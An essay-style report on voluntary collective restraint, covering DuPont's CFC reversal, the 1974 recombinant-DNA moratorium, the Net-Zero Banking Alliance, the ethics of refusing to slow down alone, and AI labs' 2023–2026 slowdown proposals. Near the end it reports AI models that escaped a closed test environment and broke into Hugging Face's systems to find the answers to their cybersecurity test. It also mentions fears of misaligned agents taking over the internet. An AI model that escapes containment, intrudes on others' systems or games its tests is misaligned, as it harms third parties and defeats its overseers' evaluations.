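In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no clear effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no clear effect on accidents. The certifiers mainly checked that a company had the right management system, so a plant could pass without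 cutting its pollution.

The American nuclear industry set up a stricter program after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects reactors, and King and Lenox report that it had twice given the federal regulator its assessment of a member. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the regulator the "gorilla in the closet". There were also fewer nuclear companies, and they competed less with each other, so the regulator shouldn't get all the credit. But an industry that really wants to bind its members can show it by giving its findings about them to someone with the power to punish them.

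### DuPont and chlorofluorocarbons

DuPont made 20 to 25 percent of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, according to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (1986). In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The next year, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if they turned out to threaten health, then spent a decade arguing that the evidence did not justify further rules.

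In September 1986 DuPont called for a worldwide limit on CFCs. In its position statement (DuPont, 1986), the company said there was no immediate danger at current emission levels, but accepted that emissions three to five times higher would do significant damage, as all the models now predicted. DuPont was asking for a limit on growth, not the deep cuts environmentalists wanted.

A worldwide limit on CFCs would have protected DuPont from a limit that applied only in the United States. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while many other countries went on selling them, and by 1986 the US government was considering new restrictions. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count this threat among the causes of DuPont's shift, along with the political impact of the Antarctic ozone hole, reported in 1985. They give most weight to profit. CFCs were earning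 less, and international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers a more profitable market in substitutes.

The prospect of selling substitutes made asking for a rule more attractive to DuPont. Substitutes would cost much more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained on sale. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* adds that DuPont's executives realized a limit on supply would raise the price of the CFCs still being sold. The US government later gave production rights to existing producers according to their past output, and Congress taxed CFCs partly to recover the windfall.

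But DuPont was not certain to win the new market. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* (1988) reported that substitutes for key uses were at least five years away and that Japanese and other foreign companies were working on them too. DuPont also kept resisting deep cuts after the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which would be surprising if it had already planned to profit from a ban.

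Early in 1988, three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* quotes the March 4 reply from the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, who wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 promise but that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. Eleven days later, a NASA-organized panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had already thinned and that CFCs were probably responsible. On March 24, Heckert told the senators that DuPont would end production, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, but he did not say when.

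Scientific evidence best explains this reversal. The market for substitutes hardly changed in those 20 days, and DuPont had the same managers, who Smith (1998) notes in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* stayed consistent through most of the company's policy changes. The 1975 promise probably helped too, because it gave the senators something to hold DuPont to once the evidence arrived. But science alone does not explain why DuPont asked for international limits in 1986, when it still saw no immediate danger. The fear of being bound alone explains that request better, and the prospect of selling substitutes made a complete phase-out much easier to accept.

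### The biologists' moratorium

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying the combined genes might escape and spread disease. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and inserting genes from viruses that might cause cancer. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work in the United States, to draw up rules.

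The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique, so the people asking for the halt were among those with the most to lose from it. They stopped immediately, without waiting for others to join, and as far as anyone knows, everyone else stopped too. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The NIH issued its rules in June 1976.

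Several things made the halt easy to comply with. It covered only a small part of molecular biology, so a scientist who gave up one experiment could do another. It lasted about seven months before the Asilomar meeting. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew each other. A result from a forbidden experiment would have been of little use to a scientist who could not publish it without embarrassment. Most of the laboratories also depended on public money, so the NIH could enforce its rules without a new law by withholding grants.

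Hardly anyone was making money from the technique either. Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the halt, but applying did not require any of the postponed experiments. Boyer's company, Genentech, was founded in 1976. By 1977 there was more to gain, and a group at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with Harvard to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. The researchers said they had destroyed the resulting clones, and they repeated the work with an approved piece of DNA.

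The biologists' request fits Hardin's idea fairly well, since they asked for rules on their own work and accepted them. They were less keen on rules written by others, and when Congress considered turning the NIH's rules into law in 1977, many biologists lobbied against the bills, none of which passed. Their opposition was not necessarily self-serving, because experiments had by then made the risks look smaller, but scientists who had only wanted to prevent a law would have acted in much the same way.

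### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In April 2021, 43 banks and the United Nations founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. A bank that stops lending to an oil company may lose the business to another bank, so each had reason to want the others bound too. That October, the alliance's umbrella group called on governments of the largest economies to put a price on carbon and require companies to publish plans for reaching net zero.

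The alliance grew to more than 140 banks, but governments mostly did not adopt those rules. The promise had no minimum membership and no penalty for leaving. In 2022 a UN-backed campaign that set standards for such alliances tightened its position on fossil fuels, and several large American banks reportedly threatened to quit because of the legal risk. In response, the umbrella group stopped requiring its alliances to belong to the campaign, which weakened the terms for every member more than two years before those banks left.

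Their legal worries had some basis. In October 2022, attorneys general in 19 American states demanded that six of the country's largest banks hand over documents about their part in the alliance. Republican politicians accused financial groups of conspiring to cut off funding to the fossil fuel industry, which would break competition law. Texas had already restricted state business with financial companies that boycott energy producers.

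After Donald Trump won the presidential election of November 2024, the banks left quickly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase and Canada's largest banks leave |
| March 2025 | Large Japanese banks begin to leave |
| April 2025 | The remaining members vote to drop the requirement to align their lending with 1.5°C of warming |
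| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| October 2025 | The remaining members vote to close the alliance |

In the five-firm assurance game, an unenforced slowdown can survive one departure but not two, because each of the three firms still slowing would then do better by racing. Each departure from the alliance also left fewer large banks to share the political attention. JPMorgan, the last of the six American banks to leave, would have been the obvious target if it had stayed.

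The American departures are weak evidence of a chain reaction, because all six banks faced the same new government, and each might have left even if the others had stayed. The later departures of British and Swiss banks are better evidence. Those banks did business in the United States but were under less pressure from American politicians, and they left only after most of their largest competitors had gone. Most members never left, but those that did included many of the biggest lenders to fossil fuel companies.

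Weakening the promise did not save the alliance, and it also drove away a member that wanted stronger action, the Dutch bank Triodos, which left after the vote of April 2025. The German bank GLS had already left in 2023 because it thought the other members were doing too little.

Many of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets. Wells Fargo dropped its target for financed emissions less than three months after leaving. It is unclear how much the alliance had changed lending. The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found in a 2024 study of European loan records that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to the polluting sectors they had targeted any more than other banks had. If the same was true elsewhere, leaving required little change in the banks' lending, while staying had exposed them to lawsuits over cuts they had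 barely begun to make.

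## Whether it is inconsistent to urge what one will not do alone

A bank that asks governments for a carbon price while it lends to oil companies invites the charge of hypocrisy. Critics bring the same charge against climate scientists who fly to conferences, and against AI companies that want a law before they slow down. Step by step, it runs:

1. You say the activity is too dangerous at its present pace.
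2. You could reduce your own part in it.
3. You do not.
4. So you are either insincere about the danger or wrong to carry on.

Critics who call this inconsistent sometimes overestimate what a person can do alone or overlook what that person has already done. A firm can usually slow down, but a chief executive who tried to slow it might be replaced by someone who wouldn't. Many people who call for a general slowdown also cut back somewhat themselves, as Kennedy did when he gave up atmospheric nuclear tests while calling for an end to all nuclear testing.

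Even when a critic has the facts right, they don't by themselves show inconsistency, because the warning is about what the rivals do together. Five boats may together take too many fish from a lake, even though any one of them could fish there harmlessly. To blame one crew for continuing to fish, the critic has to assume that anyone who thinks the total catch is too high should cut back whatever the others do, or would cut back if they were sincere.

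### Sincerity and consistency

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2000), in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, examined a similar charge of inconsistency against rich people, including himself, who want the state to redistribute wealth but keep their own while it doesn't. His lecture on the same question, *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, separates whether such people believe in equality from whether they live by it. Cohen thinks people can easily do what they believe to be wrong. Regret, or sincere criticism of others, can show that a belief is real even when the person regularly fails to act on it. So a firm that keeps racing may still mean what it says about the danger.

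The rich egalitarians Cohen knew claimed to be true to their principles, and he found it harder to see how they could be. To support that claim, they need a justification, which would show that giving their money away is not what they ought to do. An excuse would only make them less blameworthy for keeping it. Likewise, a chief executive who says "we should slow down alone, but I haven't the nerve" admits a fault. One who says "slowing alone would do no good" offers a justification, but it works only if slowing alone would in fact do no good.

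A firm can consistently prefer that everyone slow down rather than nobody, and that nobody slow down rather than itself alone. The five firms have these preferences in both games. But the ranking describes what each firm wants for itself. It does not settle whether a firm ought to accept the loss from slowing down alone, and it omits the interests of everyone else whom the technology might harm.

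The ranking is also hard to reconcile with very high estimates of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, once the risk is high enough, the leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. A leading firm that publicly puts the risk that high therefore cannot explain racing at full speed by pointing to its rival.

### Whether slowing alone does any good

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, argues that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. His example is a drive in a gas-guzzling car just for fun. Climate change will happen with or without that drive, and nobody can trace a storm or a flood to it. If a government neglects an unsafe bridge, he argues, citizens should press it to make repairs, but they need not fill the cracks themselves. Similarly, someone who thinks fuel taxes should be higher has no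 duty to mail the government the difference.

Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that a person can do harm without making a difference. If three people are enough to push an occupied car over a cliff and five are already pushing, a sixth who joins in still harms the person inside. In his view, this is because the sixth intends the harm and is doing something unusual, and neither is true of someone out for a Sunday drive. The obvious reply is that someone who joined in only for the exercise, knowing the car was occupied, would also be responsible.

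This defense works much better for a motorist than for one of five firms. Even in the countries that use the most energy per person, the average person emits about one two-billionth of the world's carbon dioxide each year. One of five firms may account for a fifth of the danger, is doing something few others can do, and has publicly acknowledged the risk.

In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) again deny that people must give up reasonable amounts of emissions produced only for enjoyment. They think dangerous climate change emerges only from enormous quantities of emissions, so one person's contribution makes no difference, just as plucking one hair makes no difference to whether a person is bald. A reply, *Don't Join the Joyride*, argues that people can have duties even when their contribution is tiny. It also denies that emissions are a case of overkill,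 in which the harm would be just as great if any one contribution were removed. The philosopher John Nolt has estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the severe suffering or death of one or two people.

For a slowdown, the answer depends on how the danger arises. Suppose that when all five firms race, there is a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would kill a million people.

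| Where the danger comes from | Chance of disaster if one firm slows | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Each racing firm adds one percentage point | 4% | 10,000 fewer |
| The first firm to finish causes it, and the other four will finish just as soon | 5% | None |
| A more reckless firm takes the lead when a careful one slows | 6% | 10,000 more |

If each firm adds its own share, a firm cannot dismiss its contribution as negligible. Cohen points out that "negligible" can mean small compared with the total or unimportant. Rescuing twenty people when five million are in need is negligible in the first sense but not the second. He adds that people who already give a little can hardly refuse to give more by saying that the larger sum would be too small to matter.

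Nobody can be sure which row is right, partly because rivals may react. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Debunking the "I Can't Make Any Difference" Rationale for Inaction* objects that people who call their own restraint useless assume they know how everyone else will act and that their own choice will influence no one.

### Harm that appears only in total

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the current reaching each of a thousand victims. Together they cause terrible pain, but no single torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could perceive the effect of that act alone.

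He was less demanding about joint benefits. In another of his examples, many people can each add a pint of water to a cart that many thirsty men will share. Each ought to add a pint if they believe that enough others will. Under this principle, a firm that expects nobody else to slow down has no duty to begin, if restraint is a contribution to a joint rescue. But if racing is part of a joint harm, the firm needs another defense, such as that the harm would be just as great without its participation.

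People who call for a slowdown tend to treat restraint as a contribution to a rescue, while their critics treat it as avoiding harm. The critics' description seems better when the firms created the danger and it falls on outsiders.

### Doing one's share when others do not

Liam Murphy's work offers a different defense, based on fairness. In *The demands of beneficence* (1993), he proposed that a duty to do good should not become more demanding as people expect fewer others to comply. Suppose ten people could relieve a famine by giving $100 each, and five refuse. The other five still owe $100 each, not $200. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Murphy argued that the real trouble with utilitarianism is that it makes unfair demands on those who comply when others don't.

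If all five firms slowed, each would be better off than if all raced, whereas a firm that slows alone suffers a loss of 4. Murphy's condition therefore seems to excuse a firm from slowing alone for a whole year. But the firm still owes something, just as the five who give still owe their $100. The condition also covers only duties to help, so it does not excuse harming others, as when a factory poisons a river because other factories do.

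Many people find even the limit too lenient. If two adults find two children drowning and one adult walks away, the other seems, under Murphy's condition, to have done enough after saving one child.

### What the caller still owes

Someone with no duty to comply alone may still have a duty to seek collective action. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks citizens must try to get their governments to act. The philosopher Baylor Johnson argued similarly in 2003 that people who share an overused resource should work for a collective agreement but need not cut back alone. Marion Hourdequin replied that integrity requires some fit between people's private conduct and the policies they support, and that private conduct can influence others.

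A difficulty for this position is that political effort can look just as futile as private restraint, since one citizen's letter rarely changes a law. *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't Be So Rich* (2020), which Chris Freiman co-wrote, uses this point against rich egalitarians, arguing that the standard reasons for not giving away one's money would also release people from any duty to support egalitarian institutions. Budolfson defends the general principle that nobody has to do what they know to be both burdensome and futile, so it matters whether the political effort is futile. For a large firm it usually isn't, because the firm has access to ministers.

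Cohen describes a device, partly designed by Martin Wilkinson, that helps separate these duties. A voter finds a bank order next to the ballot paper. The vote counts only if it decides the election for a party that will tax the voter for the benefit of the poor. The bank order takes the same amount from the voter, but only if that party loses. Someone willing to cast the vote cannot justify refusing the order by saying that giving voluntarily is harder than paying a tax. Cohen thought the device refuted Thomas Nagel, who had defended people who don't give voluntarily by saying that such decisions demand too much of the will.

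Cohen took more seriously Nagel's other reason, that people who give when their peers do not will fall behind those peers, and so will their children. Firms have the same worry about slowing alone, but it does not apply to a conditional pledge, which takes effect only if the others slow too. A firm that supports a law requiring everyone to slow should therefore be willing to pledge the same restraint on the same condition. It may have a good reason not to, such as that the pledge would break antitrust law or that it could not tell whether its rivals were cheating, but it should be able to give that reason.

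| What critics might ask of a firm | What it costs if rivals keep racing | Whether "we will not do this alone" is an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down completely | 4 over a year | Yes, if slowing alone would not reduce the danger |
| Press for a rule that binds everyone | The cost of lobbying | No |
| Pledge to slow if the others do | Nothing, if the firm can check on them | No |
| Take the cheap part of the step, such as a month's pause | About 0.33 | Only if even that would do no good |

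### "If we stop, someone worse will continue"

According to the replacement argument, restraint would make things worse, not just fail to help. In an example published in 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but can have a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams thought George could still be right to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. But anyone who judges acts only by their results would have to tell George to take the job.

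Two of Sinnott-Armstrong's examples come close to this argument, but in neither does joining in prevent anything worse. Someone may talk loudly in an airport where everyone else is already shouting, or cash a government check that comes at the expense of programs for the poor when everyone else will cash theirs. In both cases, the harm will happen whether or not the person joins in. Cohen's nearest case is the rich egalitarian who keeps the money to meet and influence powerful people. Cohen thought this might sometimes be a good reason, though more often in American politics than in British.

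The replacement argument works only if rivals would take over enough of the firm's work, and do it badly enough, to create more danger than the firm does. Suppose the firm's work creates 2 units of danger, and the same work would create 3 if rivals did it. Stopping then increases the danger only if rivals take over more than two thirds of the work. If they take over half, the danger falls from 2 to 1.5. The firm's presence may also make its rivals hurry. If that adds 0.5 to the danger of their own work, they would have to take over more than five sixths of the firm's work.

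A group that stops its work is by no means automatically replaced by a less careful one. When biologists stopped some of their experiments in 1974, less careful laboratories did not carry on with them, as far as anyone knows. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after the United States gave up its own, but it is hard to see how continued American work would have prevented that. Even when someone worse will continue, stopping does not necessarily make them more dangerous.

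All five firms can sincerely make this argument at once. Each says that the other four would continue without it, and all five may be right, because each is continuing for the same reason. They cannot all be right that whoever replaced them would be less careful, since any rival that replaced the least careful firm would be more careful. But each can still believe it, because it knows its own precautions in detail and hears about its rivals' mainly when something goes wrong. Two hostile governments may both make the argument without disagreeing about the facts, since each can consider the other's victory in a race the worse outcome.

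Self-interest makes it easier for a firm to believe that it is the careful one. Cohen's lecture opens with a passage from *Middlemarch* about the banker Bulstrode, whose desires were stronger than his beliefs and who gradually persuaded himself that the two agreed. A firm that profits from racing has good reason to ask outsiders whether its belief is true.

The replacement argument cannot justify resisting a joint rule, because if the rule stops everyone, nobody is left to take over the work. A firm that sincerely believes its rivals are more dangerous should want such a rule even more than they do, provided it can be sure they will obey.

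### Advocates who do what they recommend

Audiences often judge a recommendation by what the speaker does. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) examines a campaign in 56 Connecticut towns between 2012 and 2015 that used volunteer "ambassadors" to persuade residents to buy solar panels. Ambassadors who had bought panels through the campaign recruited 38 percent more residents than those who hadn't. More enthusiastic ambassadors might have been more likely both to buy panels and to persuade others, so the researchers also compared ambassadors by whether their homes were suitable for panels, which should be unrelated to enthusiasm. They still found an effect.

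They then tested why it happens. In an online experiment, all 399 participants read that they had accidentally overheard the ambassador's true opinion of solar panels, which was favorable for some participants and unfavorable for others. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average interest in buying panels was 4.89 when the ambassador had not bought any but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when the ambassador had bought panels but privately doubted them. People were therefore using the ambassador's purchase as evidence of belief, not mainly punishing hypocrisy.

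A firm's refusal to slow down alone is much weaker evidence of insincerity than a solar advocate's failure to buy panels. Suppose people initially think that each is as likely to be sincere as insincere. If 80 percent of sincere advocates and 10 percent of insincere ones buy panels, the chance that an advocate without panels is sincere falls to 18 percent. But if 95 percent of sincere firms and all insincere ones keep racing when nobody else slows down, the chance that a racing firm is sincere falls to 49 percent. A firm's refusal to take an easy step is stronger evidence of insincerity, more like not buying panels.

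Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, asked 3,646 Americans about an imaginary climate researcher who gives a talk advising people to use less energy and recommending one public policy, such as a carbon tax. When someone in the audience asks about his own home, he says it uses either little energy or a lot. His average credibility, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 if he used little and 0.07 if he used a lot. The same team had found a similar drop in 2016, from 0.55 to 0.00, and people were also less willing to follow the researcher's advice about saving energy if he used a lot himself.

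Part of this drop comes from how credibility was measured, because one of the six questions asked whether the researcher's behavior matched his advice. Support for the policies fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale in most cases. This is somewhat encouraging for people who call for a joint rule, since the rule can keep much of its support when its advocate loses credibility. The researcher had also told people to save energy individually, so he could be accused of ignoring his own advice, a charge that does not apply to someone who asks only for joint action.

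Credibility can also recover. In a second experiment, Attari and colleagues found that researchers who had used a lot of energy but then cut back were about as credible as those who had always used little.

### Admitting it

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, argue that people dislike hypocrites because condemning bad behavior falsely suggests that the speaker behaves well. In one of their five studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, people thought worse of someone who downloaded music illegally while condemning the practice than of someone who did it and falsely denied it. But people judged "honest hypocrites", who condemn something and admit to doing it, no more harshly than those who did the same thing without condemning anyone. Confessing to an unrelated wrong did not make people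 judge hypocrites less harshly.

A firm that says "we are racing too, and will go on until the others stop" should avoid most of the dislike that hypocrites attract, because it gives no false impression of restraint. It may still not persuade anyone. In *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, Sparkman and Attari (2020) had about 2,200 people read about an advocate who recommended a renewable electricity plan. In one version, she freely admitted that her home was among the least efficient 5 percent and that she had considered the plan but hadn't signed up. She was less credible and persuasive than an advocate who had signed up and made moderate changes, and the difference was much larger when she was an expert than when she was a neighbor. An advocate with an exemplary lifestyle did no better than the moderate one.

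The two results are compatible, since people can forgive a speaker without being convinced by her. The advocate also had no good reason for her inaction. She could have signed up that afternoon, and the plan would have worked just as well even if her neighbors hadn't. None of these experiments tested a speaker who cited other people's conduct as the reason for not acting, as most people who call for a slowdown do.

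"I will not do this alone" should therefore protect a speaker best when acting alone really would set the speaker back and do little good, and when the speaker says so from the start. It should not protect someone who has asked others to go first, who admits to racing only after a journalist finds out, or who lobbies against the joint rule in private. Even an honest statement may sound evasive. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues found in *On being honest about dishonesty* (2023) that people who admit that lying is sometimes acceptable can face harsher social penalties than hypocrites do.

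Some listeners will accuse the speaker of inconsistency whatever the speaker says. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people are most likely to point out inconsistency when they want to reject a message that threatens them. Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025), in *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, found that strong supporters of climate policy minded hypocrisy less than other people. They also found that reading about politicians' hypocrisy had no clear effect on how much people gave to environmental causes.

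A firm can partly defend itself against hostile listeners by naming the rivals it is waiting for and saying what they would have to do. Anyone can then check whether its reason for not slowing down alone still holds. If those rivals slow down and the firm keeps racing, even its supporters will find it hard to defend the firm.

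## AI developers' calls to slow down together

AI developers have rarely said which rivals they are waiting for, though their calls to slow down have become more specific since 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no major lab paused. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

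The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind refused to sign. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, objected that only the signers would stop and that nobody could monitor them. He also argued that chips would keep improving during a long pause, so that afterwards almost anyone could build a powerful system. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says he objected because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, so the labs would have had no good use for the extra time. Verification and wider membership could meet Hassabis's objection. Amodei's would hold until models became more capable, and by September 2026 he thought they were capable enough.

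### "You could just slow down"

Hassabis and Amodei appeared together in Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, "but that would require some coordination". Amodei expected AI to surpass people at nearly everything within a year or two, and said he would prefer the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei he could just slow down. He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

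Hassabis also said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause that every company and country joined, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. The article describes both men as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's account was a little different, because he thought the American companies could agree among themselves to slow down, as players in an assurance game often can, and that only China made this impossible. But if he was right, the companies could have slowed down by somewhat less than their lead over China. In January none of them offered to, perhaps partly because of competition law.

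### Anthropic separates its promises from its advice

A month later, Anthropic rewrote its policy on catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whether or not its rivals did the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company will do regardless of others and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally. It makes the replacement argument that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

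Anthropic (2026) gave some more practical reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. The US government had begun to prioritize competitiveness over safety. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards, such as security good enough to keep out the most capable governments. The company could point to one success for unilateral action, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one in 2023.

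An appendix to the new policy contains something close to a conditional pledge. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own models until it can do so. It will also delay if it is clearly ahead, but only while it believes its lead is significant. Neither promise applies in a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is when a joint slowdown would matter most. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold.

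Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if rivals did not make similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises the company would not keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the industry recommendations and the appendix on competitors.

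### The statement of June 2026

On June 4 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. It reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

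Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, and promised research on systems for checking whether developers had done so. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the passage and jokes that such posts make the reader want a Claude subscription.

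The statement is a prediction rather than a pledge. Favaro and Clark did not say which developers counted as near the frontier, how much they would have to slow, or who would decide. The statement also depends on what other developers do, not on what they promise, so if every company adopted it, each could wait for the others to slow first. Still, no other leading lab had offered as much. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not any one lab, should make such decisions.

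### A break-in and a petition

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked other companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two of them escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were searching for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized its models were responsible.

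A week later, employees of the leading labs published their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. By the end of the first day it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, but hardly anyone from Musk's company did.

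The signers asked for tools that would make a later slowdown possible, not for an immediate one, so people could sign without agreeing on whether a slowdown was already necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed but thought it negligent to have no plan. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone, complained that phrases such as "may need" and "emerging risks" hid how bad many signers thought the danger was.

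Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. Employees who signed a text their employer had helped write probably took little risk, though the 267 anonymous signers may have felt differently. The petition is therefore better evidence of what the companies were willing to say in public than of what their staff would give up. It still created some useful common knowledge, since everyone at each lab could see that senior people at the others shared their worry.

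### Amodei's essay and Sacks's dare

In his essay, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee, and he said Anthropic would accept them without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not propose to halt training, and he thought democracies could slow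 down only by as much as their lead over China.

Rivals replied the same day. Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, that Altman agreed ninety minutes later, and that Hassabis said that evening the direction was correct but the details needed work. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that Altman promised to bring in outside evaluators too, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. Neither report mentions a comparable promise from Musk or Hassabis that day.

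David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But a company that sincerely wanted a coordinated slowdown could still refuse, because in both versions of the five-firm game a firm loses by slowing alone. Sacks had also spent the day promoting the argument that a slowdown would help America's adversaries, so he was daring the companies to do something he thought unwise. However, he had challenged the two leading companies together, and either could at least take a partial step.

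| Call | Main audience | What the speakers offered | Could outsiders check it? | Cost to the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI labs, then governments | Nothing | There was nothing to check | Very little for most signers, who were not training such models |
| Davos, January 2026 | Political and business leaders | A preference for slowing if others did | No | None |
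| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Rivals, regulators and its own staff | Delay if clearly ahead, or if every competitor has strong safeguards | Partly, but Anthropic judges the conditions | None until a condition is met |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Other developers and governments | An expectation of slowing if others near the frontier verifiably do | Not until someone builds the means | Some ridicule and suspicion |
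| Employees' petition, July 2026 | US government | Nothing | The named signatures, yes | Some risk at work |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Rivals and democratic governments | Evaluators at once, limits on pace if others join | The evaluators, yes | Loss of some secrecy |

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

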